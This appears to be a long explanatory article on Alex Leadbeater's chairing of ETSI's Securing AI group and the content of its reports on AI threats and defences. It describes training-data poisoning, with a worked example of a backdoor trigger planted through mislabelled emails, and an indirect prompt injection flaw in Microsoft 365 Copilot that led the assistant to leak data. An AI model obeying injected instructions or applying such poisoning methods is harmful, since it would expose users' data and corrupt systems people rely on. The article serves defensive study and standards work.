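# Alex Leadbeater and ETSI's standards for securing artificial intelligence

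## Leadbeater's career and the founding of ETSI's Securing AI group

Alex Leadbeater is a British engineer who works on the security of telecommunications networks and on the standards that govern it. From January 2020 to February 2023 he chaired the Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI) at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The consultant Scott Cadzow succeeded him in February 2023. In December 2023 ETSI replaced the group with a Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI), which Cadzow has chaired since its first meeting. Leadbeater's longest-running post at ETSI is chair of TC CYBER, its general cyber security committee. ETSI's *TC CYBER Activity Report 2019* lists him as chair, as does a 2026 ETSI flyer.

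### From satellites to standards committees

Leadbeater took a master's degree in electronic engineering at the University of Warwick in 1999 and began work in the satellite industry. He then moved to BT, the British telecoms group, where he held technical, design and regulatory posts. KNect365's *Alex Leadbeater*, a speaker profile from his BT years, gives his title as Head of Global Obligations and Futures for BT Security. The obligations are those that governments place on network operators, which must keep their networks secure, protect customers' privacy and help the police with lawful requests.

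Leadbeater came to AI late in a career in network security. His standards work goes back to about 2001. When ETSI (2025) made him a Fellow, it said he had attended his first SA3 meeting 24 years earlier. SA3 is the security group of 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, and Leadbeater has advised it on law-enforcement obligations since 3G. While he ran ISG SAI, he also chaired TC CYBER, SA3's subgroup on regulation, and ETSI's security group for network functions virtualisation, the practice of running a network's functions as software on general-purpose computers instead of on dedicated equipment.

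In January 2023, Leadbeater left BT for the GSMA, the mobile industry's association, which says it unites over 1,000 operators and related businesses (GSMA, 2025). ETSI's *Alex Leadbeater*, the biography on the institute's website in 2026, lists him as the GSMA's Technical Security Director, chair of TC CYBER, and chair of the programme committee for ETSI's security conference. However, ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) CYBER (cybersecurity) Activity Report 2023* lists his affiliation as Maketh Secure, a name that appears in neither biography.

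### ETSI and the force of its documents

According to Mavrona's *ETSI Conference* (2025), ETSI grew out of a 1987 European Commission green paper. It is a not-for-profit body based in Sophia Antipolis, in the south of France, with more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including manufacturers, network operators, universities and government departments. ETSI, CEN and CENELEC are the three standards organisations officially recognised by the EU. Leadbeater called ETSI the most commercially minded of the three in Cybersecurity Magazine's *Interview with Alex Leadbeater, Chair of TC Cyber at ETSI*.

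ETSI's traditional working body is the technical committee, which covers a field of technology and answers to the institute's Board and General Assembly. An industry specification group is lighter and quicker to set up. According to an ETSI leaflet from 2008, when the format was new, four members were enough to start one. According to ETSI's *Standards development and committees*, such a group chooses its own work programme, has its own voting rules, and drafts and approves its own documents. Organisations outside ETSI can take part once they sign an agreement, but they cannot vote or hold office.

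That freedom has a limit, which later determined what happened to ISG SAI. ETSI (2023) explained that its directives bar industry specification groups from taking on work that falls under a standardisation request. A standardisation request is the Commission's formal order to named standards bodies to write standards in support of a law.

The two kinds of body also produce different documents. The table takes its definitions from ETSI's *Understanding standards* and its approval rules from ETSI's *Standards making process*.

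| Document | What it contains | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Group Report | Information only | The industry specification group that produced it |
| Group Specification | Requirements, explanation or both | The industry specification group that produced it |
| Technical Specification | Requirements, for use quickly | The technical committee that drafted it |
| European Standard (EN) | Requirements that meet European needs or answer a standardisation request | National standards bodies, in a weighted vote |
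| Harmonised standard | A European Standard that answers a standardisation request linked to a law | National standards bodies of the EU states; the Commission must then cite it in the EU's Official Journal |

None of these documents is compulsory in itself. A Group Report contains no requirements, so a company cannot comply with one. A company can comply with a Technical Specification, and a customer can write one into a contract, but only the committee responsible for it has approved the text. A European Standard needs 71% of the weighted national votes, and national bodies then adopt it as their own, but it has no particular legal effect until the Commission cites it. After that, a manufacturer that follows the standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

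### The founding of ISG SAI

ETSI (2019) announced the new group on 2 October 2019. Its five founding members were BT; the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority; the UK arm of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei; the Spanish operator Telefónica; and C3L, Scott Cadzow's consultancy. The group first met on 23 October. By March 2020, according to slides from ETSI (2020), it had 33 members and six participants from outside the institute, with the European Commission attending as a counsellor. ETSI described it as the first technology standardisation group to focus on securing AI.

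ETSI's stated reason for founding the group was that autonomous machines may make decisions that work against the people who rely on them, whether by design or through someone's malice. Security teams usually identify what needs protection, protect it, detect attacks and respond to them. ETSI held that this cycle needs to be re-examined when an autonomous machine is involved.

The group drew three aims from this: to protect AI components from attack, to protect against attackers who use AI to strengthen more conventional attacks, and to examine how AI could be used for defence, for example to improve existing countermeasures. ETSI called this work "pre-standardisation", meaning that ISG SAI was to set out the problems so that somebody could write binding technical requirements later.

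Leadbeater became chair at the second meeting, on 20 January 2020. The members appointed Kate Reed of the NCSC and Tieyan Li of Huawei as his vice-chairs. In the announcement by ETSI (2020), he called securing AI "a vital topic that affects many stakeholders" and said he looked forward to the group's work.

The group by then had five pieces of work under way. Each had a rapporteur, the person who leads the drafting.

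| Work item | Rapporteur | Planned document | Adopted | Due for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Ontology | Scott Cadzow, C3L | Group Report | October 2019 | September 2020 |
| Data Supply Chain | Kate Reed, NCSC | Group Report | October 2019 | September 2020 |
| Security Testing of AI | Martin Schneider, Fraunhofer FOKUS | Group Specification | October 2019 | November 2020 |
| Securing AI Problem Statement | Philip Mills, Queen's University Belfast | Group Report | January 2020 | October 2020 |
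| Mitigation Strategy | Hsiao-Ying Lin, Huawei | Group Report | January 2020 | January 2021 |

The threat ontology was meant to settle vocabulary, since ETSI believed there was not yet any agreement on what counted as an attack on AI. The problem statement would describe the difficulties specific to AI systems, above all data poisoning (tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves) and evasion (crafting an input that a trained model gets wrong). The founders planned to model it on ETSI's earlier security problem statement for virtualised networks, which ETSI said had done much to shape work in that field. Leadbeater also chaired the security group for those networks. The remaining items covered where training data comes from, defences, and testing.

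Four of the five concern the first aim, AI as the target of an attack. Only the ontology was also to cover AI as attacker and defender, so the early programme was narrower than the three aims.

The timetable for testing was optimistic. The group meant to approve its testing document in November 2020, but ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* lists security testing among the unfinished work that passed to the new committee more than three years later. The slides of March 2020 had already given two reasons why testing an AI system is hard: the system may change as it learns, and the tester does not know every correct answer in advance.

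### What the chair decides

BT led none of the five work items, and Leadbeater was not rapporteur for any of them. As chair, he had little formal power over what the documents said. ETSI's current *Chair's Guide* requires a chair to circulate the agenda at least 30 days before any decision-making meeting, keep the work programme up to date, report to the institute's Board on request, and remain strictly impartial. The chair's task on every draft is to bring the members to consensus, which at ETSI means general agreement with no sustained opposition. The meeting report must record any continuing objections.

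When consensus fails, the chair can call a vote of the members and must define the question clearly beforehand. The threshold is normally 71% of the votes cast, though an industry specification group may adopt another rule, such as a simple majority, or tie the right to vote to attendance at earlier meetings. Under ETSI's general rules, a proposal for new work needs the support of at least four members and the agreement of the group, so the chair does not decide it alone.

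This leaves a chair with real procedural influence, because the chair judges when a discussion has gone on long enough and how to phrase the question that ends it. Only people at the group's meetings would have seen how Leadbeater used that influence.

The group's reports therefore cannot be taken as statements of Leadbeater's own opinions. Each Group Report carries a notice that it represents the views of the members who took part in the group, and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership. Its recommendations show what a few dozen organisations, including Huawei and a British government agency, were prepared to agree on. Leadbeater may have agreed with all of them, but only his own talks and interviews can show that.

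### A new chair and a new committee

In February 2023, about a month after Leadbeater's move to the GSMA, the members of ISG SAI elected Cadzow as chair at their 17th meeting. He came from one of the founding firms and had led the work on the threat ontology. In its notice of the election, ETSI (2023) set out his plans, which were wider than the original programme. Cadzow wanted the group to become the centre of excellence on securing AI for the EU and other standards bodies. He also thought AI had to be safe, societal and suitable, and read these words into the "S" of SAI alongside "securing".

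This widened the group's scope. The three aims of 2019 all concern attack and defence, whereas a concern for society includes harms that involve no breach of a computer system. One of the four Group Reports that ISG SAI published in 2023 dealt with deepfakes, and the plans for the new committee included protecting people whom AI-generated content might target. ETSI's 2026 web page for the committee, *TC SAI*, lists the three original aims and a fourth, on the societal security and safety of AI.

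The change of status had a more practical cause: the EU was preparing its AI Act, and the Commission would want standards to go with it. As an industry specification group, ISG SAI could not work on standards covered by a standardisation request, but a technical committee could. ETSI also had the Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, and the NIS2 directive, on the security of networks and essential services, in mind when it announced the change in October 2023. Two days later Cadzow told ETSI's security conference that the group would close after four years in a "pre-standards role" and return, "Phoenix like", as a committee. In his slides, *The Challenge of Standards for Securing AI* (Cadzow, 2023), he said the group had mostly given guidance and was now moving into technical work with binding requirements.

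ETSI's industry specification group on quantum-safe cryptography, founded in 2015, became a working group inside TC CYBER, the committee that Leadbeater chairs, in 2017. ISG SAI instead became a separate committee, which now works alongside TC CYBER.

TC SAI met for the first time on 4 December 2023 and elected Cadzow. It adopted 11 work items, some inherited from ISG SAI and some new (ETSI, 2023). One was the committee's first Technical Specification, a security framework for the computing platforms that AI runs on.

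## Leadbeater's case for security standards made for AI

Leadbeater was no longer chair by the time TC SAI began to write requirements. His case for such requirements is scattered across two interviews, a press release, a magazine article and some slides, nearly all from 2020 to 2022. He seems to have said nothing of substance about AI in public since 2023. In the conference programmes of ETSI (2024) and ETSI (2025), he opens the event and chairs general sessions while others give the talks on AI. GSMA's *MWC25 blog* (2025) quotes him only on threats to mobile networks.

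### Why old precautions are not enough

Leadbeater based his case on the parts of an AI system that ordinary IT lacks. In *The Common Ground of AI Ethics and Security Concerns*, a 2021 interview with 6GWorld, he listed data sources, models, algorithms and feedback loops, and said each brought complexities that security people would have to consider. An attacker can target any of them, for instance by tampering with the training data, which doesn't require breaking into the finished system. Leadbeater concluded that engineers could not simply copy the precautions they had used for older technology.

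His interview with Cybersecurity Magazine gives a better idea of which precautions he meant. The interview is undated, but he refers to ETSI's AI group as already at work, so it is later than September 2019. He said that the practice of defending a network with firewalls around its edges was ending, and that AI would change this approach further. A firewall controls what traffic enters a network, but it cannot detect that an image has been altered to make a model misclassify it.

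In July 2022, ETSI's magazine, *Enjoy!*, printed a more careful version of the argument in an article signed by Leadbeater (ETSI, 2022). He wrote that many basic security risks are the same for AI as for any other system, but that nobody should assume older techniques will fully stop "related or equivalent attacks" on AI. Engineers first have to identify the threats specific to adding AI, then choose defences against them. This is hardest when a company adds AI to an old system whose designers never considered it. Leadbeater had told 6GWorld that AI tends to "creep into things relatively unintended", which suggests he thought such cases were common.

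*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independently supports this step. It states that learning from data creates additional security problems both in training and in use. Its list of attacks also helps explain one of Leadbeater's bolder statements, that the theft of models and training data creates "completely new risks" for developers. Companies have always had secrets to lose, but the "oracle" attacks listed in the draft are a new way of losing them. In these attacks, an outsider sends a model queries, as any customer would, and works out from the answers how it is built or what data trained it.

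### How far the damage spreads

Leadbeater's second point was about scale. He told Cybersecurity Magazine that an attacker who compromises one user can do damage that is "relatively contained", but that if someone hacks an AI algorithm with access to everything, "nothing is potentially more catastrophic". He also asked how poisoning one algorithm would affect the larger set of products and services around it. This is a separate danger, which arises when many products depend on the same model.

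In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw relevant to the first danger. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. An outsider could email the employee instructions written for the assistant. When the employee later asked the assistant an ordinary question, it could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

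The case supports Leadbeater on how an attacker gets in. The outsider needed only text that the assistant would read, not a password or a malicious program. TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* lists this technique, indirect prompt injection, among the risks behind ETSI's later baseline standard for AI.

The case is less clear on the extent of the damage. Copilot works with the permissions of the employee it serves, so the outsider could have reached roughly what that employee could reach, which is close to the contained case in Leadbeater's comparison. The catastrophe he describes requires a system with far wider permissions than any one user has. An ordinary program with the same permissions would be dangerous too. The obvious remedy, giving each system only the access its task needs, is among the oldest in computer security. This step of the argument is therefore about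 access, and it applies to AI in particular only because companies have reason to give an assistant wide access and an attacker can steer it with a sentence.

### Security and ethics

Leadbeater wanted standards to give the public assurance about AI. In the 6GWorld interview, he asked how a citizen using an AI application could "prove" that it was unbiased, get "some assurance" that it was secure, and "at least be given some assurance" that it worked as intended. His wording weakened from proof to assurance, which is the more realistic aim. In the 2022 article, he accepted that no defence, single or layered, gives complete security or complete legal certainty all of the time.

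He thought this assurance had to begin with security. He told 6GWorld that people find ethics easier to grasp, especially when a system visibly goes wrong, while the security beneath it is hidden. To ensure that an AI acts ethically and that nobody can manipulate it, he said, "you have to have some form of assured trust underneath". His example was chatbots that had turned "accidentally racist" because their makers had not got the security or the feedback loops right. His explanation fits chatbots that learn from their users, since a group of users can teach them to be abusive.

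In the same 6GWorld article, Kathleen Walch, an analyst at the research firm Cognilytica, described a lending system that approved loans more often for people born in even years than for people born in odd ones. The system had found a correlation in its data that was unrelated to anyone's ability to get a loan. Nobody had attacked it, so even perfect security would not have corrected the bias. Tabassi and colleagues likewise treat data bias and design flaws as unintentional, and therefore outside the scope of security against attackers.

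Security is therefore not sufficient for ethical behaviour. Nor is it always necessary, since a lending model that nobody attacks can treat applicants fairly with no protection. But an applicant would have no grounds for relying on that model, because someone could have changed it since the last test. Leadbeater was right in the sense that security is needed to "ensure" ethical behaviour, which is the word he used. The group took a broader view under Cadzow. When he was elected, ETSI (2023) said that AI "cannot only be secure".

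Leadbeater also saw that the two aims can conflict. He wrote in 2022 that many defences filter or restrict the data that a model learns from or receives, and that this "may introduce some level of bias, exclusion or other diversity reduction". Suppose a bank discards unusual records from its training data in case an attacker planted them. If people from a small minority have unusual records, the model becomes harder to poison but worse at judging those people. Leadbeater proposed tuning the defences to each use and model, with defences that adapt in real time for some sensitive applications. That is sensible, but it makes a common standard harder to write, since a setting that suits one system may be unfair in another.

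### Openness and the attacker

Leadbeater told 6GWorld that some blocking techniques are fairly public because browser vendors and others want transparency and tell users something about how the techniques work. Attackers feel no duty to be open about their own methods. Each improvement in defence also pushes attackers to improve, so defenders' ethical openness can help to drive the contest between them.

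Leadbeater made this claim about certain blocking tools, not about defenders and attackers in general. Publishing a defence does not always weaken it. Cryptographers publish their main algorithms, which stay secure because the key is secret. A filter that recognises adverts or hostile inputs often has nothing like a key, so anyone who learns its rule can design something to get past it. Leadbeater's point holds for defences of this kind, which are common in AI.

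It is also hard to reconcile with his wish for citizens to understand the systems they use, since attackers can read an explanation written for citizens too. He did not say in the interview how much a company should disclose.

Leadbeater's employer, the GSMA, has since described a related imbalance. Its *CEO Briefing* (2026), which he did not sign, warned mobile operators that attackers can adopt new AI models faster because privacy and security rules do not bind them. That disadvantage for defenders comes from delay rather than from the disclosure Leadbeater had described.

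### Was nobody else discussing it?

When ISG SAI published its problem statement in January 2021, ETSI (2021) quoted Leadbeater as saying that there was much discussion of AI ethics "but none on standards around securing AI", a claim that was wrong if taken literally.

The NIST draft had come out on 30 October 2019, a week after ISG SAI first met. It was meant to inform "future standards and best practices" for the security of machine learning, and NIST took public comments on it until mid-December. The same month, a working group of China's national committee for information security standards produced TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019). It has sections on the AI security work of NIST, the engineers' association IEEE, the UN's telecoms agency ITU, and the joint technical committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.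 An appendix lists security-related standards from that committee's AI subcommittee, SC 42. Some of these may concern safety more than security, because Chinese uses one word for both. Even so, the white paper shows that security standards for AI were being discussed, and Huawei, whose UK arm helped to found ISG SAI, was one of its institutional authors.

Leadbeater's own slides are also evidence against the claim. Three weeks later, in *Vision of the Future* (Leadbeater, 2021), he complained that standards bodies still tended to duplicate each other's work and could coordinate better, and he gave AI security as one of four examples.

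Leadbeater's narrower claim about ETSI's group holds up. He told Cybersecurity Magazine that ETSI had the only standards group "specifically looking at underlying AI security", and wrote in 2022 that ISG SAI was the first group created specifically to study the problem. The NIST and Chinese documents don't contradict this, because they came from bodies with wider duties. ETSI's director-general, Luis Jorge Romero, was less careful in the same issue of *Enjoy!*, where he wrote that no standards organisation had addressed the security of AI before 2019.

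Leadbeater's case would have been stronger if nobody else had been working on the subject, because any standard would then have been an improvement. Several bodies already were, so ETSI had to show that a dedicated group would add something. His argument about AI's additional parts is the better reason for creating one.

### What he wanted from standards

Leadbeater set out his views on what a standard should do mostly in talks about other technologies. In the February 2021 slides, for a panel on the EU's plans for security certification, he said standards should set a common minimum baseline against defined threats. The bar had to be achievable and still add something, which he measured as the gap between how secure products are and how secure they need to be. He reused the slide for telecom security specialists in *Whole System Security Challenges in Virtualised Networks* (Leadbeater, 2022),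 adding that it must be possible to move the bar over time.

In both sets of slides, Leadbeater treats security as a cost that a well-targeted rule can reduce. Overlapping rules waste money, and overly detailed ones can keep new firms out of the market and go out of date when threats change. He wrote that regulation and certification "have failed" if the user does not get the intended protection.

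Leadbeater told Cybersecurity Magazine, in a discussion of connected household devices, that he would rather certify manufacturers and their processes than single products. If a product passed, he would conclude that the test had not been good enough, and he expected that the product would probably fail later against a threat nobody had known about. He thought a company that designs for security from the start will at least fix its mistakes quickly. He wanted the same habits taught in universities and perhaps in schools.

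The reasoning also applies well to AI, because a system may keep changing after it is tested. But Leadbeater's citizen wants to know whether a particular system is unbiased and working as intended. Certifying the maker's process would not fully establish this, so someone would still have to test the system itself.

He also wanted standards to be open to all during development and free to read once published (Leadbeater, 2020, *Achievements of Cybersecurity Standardisation & Rolling Plan*). This was already ETSI's practice, and the same slides advertise more than 45,000 free publications. He also admitted in them that technology "will always outpace standards & certification".

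The table shows how far he applied each of these views to AI himself.

| View | What he was discussing | Applied to AI by name? |
|---|---|---|
| A common, achievable baseline | EU certification plans (2021); virtualised telecom networks (2022) | Only indirectly: AI was one of the EU priorities under discussion in 2021 |
| A bar that can move | Virtualised telecom networks (2022) | No |
| Certifying makers' processes | Connected devices (undated interview); software design in general (2021) | No |
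| Standards free to read | Cybersecurity certification (2020) | No |
| Technology outpaces standards | Certification in general (2020); EU certification plans (2021) | Yes: in 2021 he gave 5G and AI as examples |
| Standards bodies duplicate work | EU certification plans (2021) | Yes: AI security was one of his examples |

Leadbeater came closest to calling for AI security requirements that change over time in the 2022 article. He wrote that the threats and AI's path towards a possible artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broadly human abilities, are not always predictable, so the group's work would have to keep changing. He expected the EU's AI Act to increase the need for security standards. He also said that European Commission researchers had cited three of the group's reports while the Act was at an early stage, but did not name the researchers or their publication.

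He was less sure about timing. In the 2021 slides, he asked when in its development a new technology should be certified, but did not answer. He also warned that "the answer is not always more standards" and asked whether existing ones could serve as a framework if their assumptions about threats still held. By his own argument, those assumptions often would not hold for AI.

Leadbeater noted in 2021 that harmonised standards may give legal certainty but are "far from agile", while Technical Specifications are faster to write and update but give less certainty. ISG SAI could publish neither type. That year he told 6GWorld that he wanted a high-level view of the problem over the next one and a half to two years, after which the group would start to develop technical defences. He left the chair at about the time that work was due to begin.

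## What the group's reports say about threats, training data and defences

ISG SAI published the four main reports of Leadbeater's term between December 2020 and January 2022. The problem statement came first, followed by the reports on defences and on training data. The last was the threat ontology, in which the group meant to settle the vocabulary. All four are Group Reports, which are not binding.

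An invented case helps to compare them. A company buys 200,000 emails, labelled "safe" or "phishing", from a supplier to train a phishing filter. Someone at the subcontractor that labelled them has added 200 phishing emails containing the phrase "blue harbour" and marked them safe. The filter learns to associate the phrase with safe emails. It catches ordinary phishing well, but an attacker can get a phishing email through by including "blue harbour".

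### Where things can go wrong

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020) treats security as the protection of three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can access information. Integrity means information and the methods for processing it are accurate and complete. Availability means the system works when an authorised user needs it.

The group divided the life of a machine-learning system into eight stages and looked at each stage for problems that ordinary software does not have. The first two columns of the table follow ETSI (2020), and the third applies them to the email filter.

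| Stage | Properties at risk | The email filter |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Integrity | The company buys emails it did not collect |
| Data curation | Integrity | The subcontractor's false labels look like all the others |
| Model design | Only the usual software problems | No special problem |
| Software build | Only the usual software problems | No special problem |
| Training | All three | The filter learns to trust the phrase |
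| Testing | Availability | The test emails do not expose the fault |
| Deployment | All three | An attacker sends phishing emails with the phrase |
| Upgrades | Integrity and availability | Retraining on the same emails keeps the fault |

Testing may not reveal the problem to the company. Developers usually test a model on data they held back from training. Here the held-back emails come from the same supplier, so any poisoned ones among them are also marked "safe", and the test counts the filter as correct when it lets them through. The group recommended adversarial testing, in which testers search for inputs that make the system fail, and wanted standard methods for it, but testers who don't know about "blue harbour" have little reason to try it.

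The group distinguished four types of attack: poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering. It counted carelessly collected data as an accidental form of poisoning. Evasion targets a finished model, as when an attacker alters a malicious program until a detector classifies it as harmless.

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger. The attacker must act twice, once to plant it during training and again to set it off when the system is in use. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, and the subcontractor's employee used this method.

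Reverse engineering covers attempts to learn a model's secrets, as in the NIST draft's "oracle" attacks. An attacker may build a working copy of the model, find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct an input from the model's answer.

There was little evidence that criminals were doing any of this. ETSI's group acknowledged that theoretical attacks were plentiful but serious attacks in practice were less common. It listed six "real world use cases and attacks", but four of them involve using AI to deceive people by imitation: deepfakes, copied handwriting, synthetic voices and fake conversation. Only the other two, on ad-blockers and disguised malware, involve attacks on a machine-learning system.

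### What makes a threat an AI threat

The group addressed the vocabulary of AI threats in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022). In information science, an ontology maps the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Security engineers more often use a taxonomy, which sorts things by the single relation "is a", so forgery is a manipulation, and a manipulation is a threat. An ontology adds other relations between categories, which the group wrote as a subject, a verb and an object, such as "threat agent enacts threat".

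In the email case, a taxonomy would file the false labels under "information corruption". An ontology could also record that the subcontractor's employee corrupts the emails, that the filter depends on the emails, and that the company's customers depend on the filter. An engineer can use those links to work out who is harmed by a false label. The group's example was an attacker who must first pose as an authorised user to corrupt data. A taxonomy lists the two acts separately and cannot easily show that one makes the other possible.

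The group also expressed the idea as an equation, Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ + µ. Y is the field to explain, each X is a concept, each β is the strength of that concept's connection to the field, and µ stands for whatever nobody has thought of. The equation was only an illustration, and the group gave no values for its terms.

The stated purpose was to distinguish AI threats from all others, but the distinction turned out to be modest for attackers who use AI. The group classed an AI attacker as another kind of threat agent, one that can observe the results of an attack and adapt. ETSI's established method calculates risk as impact multiplied by likelihood. The group argued that an attacker's use of AI mostly raises the likelihood, because automation makes it easy to try many targets, while the loss from one successful fraud stays about the same.

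The group wrote more about AI as a target. In conventional software, a programmer decides how the program reacts to each input. A trained model gets its behaviour from data, so changing the data changes how it behaves. Its outputs are also probabilistic, so a small change in them may be due to chance or tampering. The damage is hard to reverse. Even if the company finds and deletes the 200 emails, the filter will still treat "blue harbour" as safe until the company retrains it.

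The group also sorted attacks by whether the attacker wants a model to do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing or reveal something it shouldn't. These three categories are easier to remember than the four types, and poisoning and backdoors both fall under "learn".

It came too late to make the earlier reports consistent. In March 2021 the group had defined poisoning as an attack that lowers a model's accuracy, and treated backdoors separately. That August it used "poisoning" for any tampering that makes a model behave as the attacker wants. In 2016 internet trolls taught a chatbot to be offensive. The problem statement discusses this under "bias", while the report on training data calls it data poisoning. These differences could matter in a contract. If the email company's supplier promised data "free from poisoning" in the March sense, it could argue that it had kept that promise, since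 the filter's overall accuracy has hardly suffered.

### How training data gets corrupted

Conventional security works largely by restricting access, but a machine-learning system needs a steady supply of data, much of it from outside. The group examined that supply in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021). The data may come from sensors, company records, the open internet, a commercial seller or the output of another model. Different firms may then store, clean and label it.

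ETSI (2021) described three main ways to corrupt training data. An attacker can change the labels, add false examples or, with full access to the data, alter existing examples. New research at the time suggested that changing the order of the data during training could also do harm. The group thought curation offered the greatest opportunity for harmful changes, because curators have to handle the raw data and its labels. Outsourcing curation adds to the risk, particularly if one subcontractor serves several companies.

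The group relied on a 2020 study by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman for its account of how British organisations manage their data. The study is listed in the group's references as not publicly available, so readers cannot check this evidence, which is awkward in a report about knowing where information comes from.

The group found no published case in which a compromised data supply chain had caused substantial harm. It pointed out that a skilled, targeted attack would be hard to detect, so attacks could have gone unnoticed. That is fair, but it leaves the size of the threat unknown. There was better evidence that such attacks were possible. Researchers had shown in 2008 that poisoned training data could make a spam filter unusable. In another experiment, a fairly small number of malicious records in a medical dataset greatly changed the recommended dose of an anticoagulant for more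 than half of the patients.

Many of the controls that ETSI's group recommended are ordinary good practice: up-to-date software, strong authentication, access only for those who need it, and minimum security standards for suppliers. For the data itself, it described a check based on cryptography:

1. The supplier runs the data through a hash function, which produces a short value that will almost certainly differ if anyone changes the data.
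2. The supplier signs that value digitally.
3. The buyer checks the signature, calculates the hash again and compares the two values.

This would expose anyone who altered the emails on their way from the supplier to the company. It would not expose the subcontractor's employee if the supplier signed the collection after the labelling, because a valid signature shows only that the data has not changed since it was signed. The group noted that a handler can also apply the protection at an individual step and store the result for later checks. If the supplier had signed the emails before sending them for labelling, the company could compare the two versions and trace the 200 additions to the subcontractor.

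The group also considered federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting adjustments to a central server. This can dilute one attacker's influence, but it lets any participant introduce poisoned examples that the others cannot inspect.

The group found no law, policy or standard that dealt specifically with the security of AI data supply chains. Most of the relevant legislation was about privacy. It might require the email company to protect the names in the emails, but it would do little to keep false labels out of the training set. The group also saw a way to misuse privacy law. If enough people demanded the deletion of their records, a model trained on those records might no longer be valid.

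This finding supports Leadbeater's case for standards written for AI, at least for training data. But the group also thought that ordinary security practice could deal with many of the threats.

### Defences and their limits

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021) surveys research on defending deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. The group sorted defences by the attack they address and by whether they change the model. "Model enhancement" defences change the model, for example by retraining it, while "model-agnostic" defences leave it unchanged and usually work on its inputs or outputs.

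This distinction helps a company that cannot modify a model already in use, because it can use only the model-agnostic defences. The group's sentence on this point reverses the two kinds of defence, an error that would be more serious in a document that set requirements.

| Attack | Defences that change the model | Defences that leave it unchanged | A limit the group identified |
|---|---|---|---|
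| Poisoning | Screen the training data; limit its effect during training | Combine the answers of several models | Enough trustworthy data is hard to get |
| Backdoor | Remove triggers from the data; retrain the model | Look for triggers in inputs; test the model for backdoors | Many methods depend on assumptions about the trigger |
| Evasion | Train on hostile examples | Detect or clean hostile inputs | Attackers can adapt to a known defence |
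| Model stealing | Add a watermark | Limit queries; make answers less precise | A watermark does not prevent the theft |
| Data extraction | Add noise during training | Limit queries; blur confidence scores | Noise during training can cost a lot of accuracy |

The email company might begin with "reject on negative impact", which trains a model with and without each example and discards the examples that make it worse. Testing 200,000 emails this way would take about 200,000 extra training runs. The method could also miss the poisoned emails, because they barely affect the filter's performance on ordinary ones. A later version groups the examples by origin and tests each group, so 40 sources would need only about 40 extra runs. This version works only if the company has accurate records of where the emails came from, which a supplier may not have kept.

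Other methods look for the trigger. One examines the activity in the last hidden layer of the neural network, where emails containing "blue harbour" may form a separate cluster from genuinely safe ones. The company could remove that cluster and retrain. If it cannot retrain, it could make many small edits to each incoming email and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays "safe" despite many edits, that suggests the email contains a trigger. The group warned that this assumption does not always hold. Researchers had also designed several of the surveyed methods for images, so the company would have to adapt them to text.

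Defences against evasion were the least stable. Some researchers compressed images to erase an attacker's subtle distortions, and others then produced distortions that survived compression. ETSI's group wrote that people were proposing and breaking new defences "at high speed". It still thought a breakable defence could be useful, because attackers need more effort to adapt to it.

Mathematical proof offers firmer protection within narrow limits. Such a proof aims to show that the model gives the same answer for every altered input within a set distance of the original. Exact methods worked only on small networks, while approximate methods could handle larger ones. Both depend on a measure of distance, and the usual measures do not match human perception well. An attacker can therefore make a change that is beyond the distance the proof covers but that a person would hardly notice.

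Watermarking uses a backdoor as a defence. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then tries those inputs on a suspected copy. This can help prove ownership after a theft, but the owner may never be able to test a copy that the thief keeps private.

The group said that most of these methods came from academic research and relied on assumptions that a user would have to check. It expected particular defences to become less effective, but the reasoning behind them to stay useful. Researchers were still working out how defences against different attacks interfere with one another, so the email company could not assume that adding more defences would make it safer.

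### The successor documents

TC SAI has since reissued all four reports. Three became Technical Reports, which a technical committee publishes for information and which contain no requirements. These three changed little. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), TR 104 222, has the same headings as the 2021 version. The new problem statement, TR 104 221, came out in January 2025 and has almost the same table of contents as the old one (ETSI, 2025). The scope of TR 104 048, the successor to the report on training data, is worded almost the same as the original's.

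The ontology changed more. TC SAI updated and extended it into a Technical Specification, TS 104 050, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025). Cadzow (2025) described it in his slides, *Polish presidency AI workshop*, as a common terminology aligned with that of CEN and ISO. A common terminology addresses the confusion over terms in the group's early work, and the committee needed settled terms before it could write requirements such as those in its baseline standard.

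### How the reports have aged

The group wrote its reports for AI systems built for specific tasks, and its ontology described general intelligence as "decades away at least". OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after the ontology came out. Companies now use one model to write, program and act on a user's behalf.

If the email company replaced its filter with an assistant that reads and answers messages, an attacker would not need to poison anything. Instructions hidden in an email might be enough, as in the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw. The group's terms can describe this attack, since the attacker is making the model do the wrong thing, but its defences against evasion suit it less well. Many of them assume the attacker slightly distorts an input that has one correct label, whereas an email containing instructions is ordinary text and an assistant may have many acceptable replies.

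In the ontology, the group did warn that poisoning in a model trained by somebody else can carry over into the systems built on it, and that further training on local data does not necessarily remove it. This danger has grown since, as many companies now adapt such models and may never see the original data.

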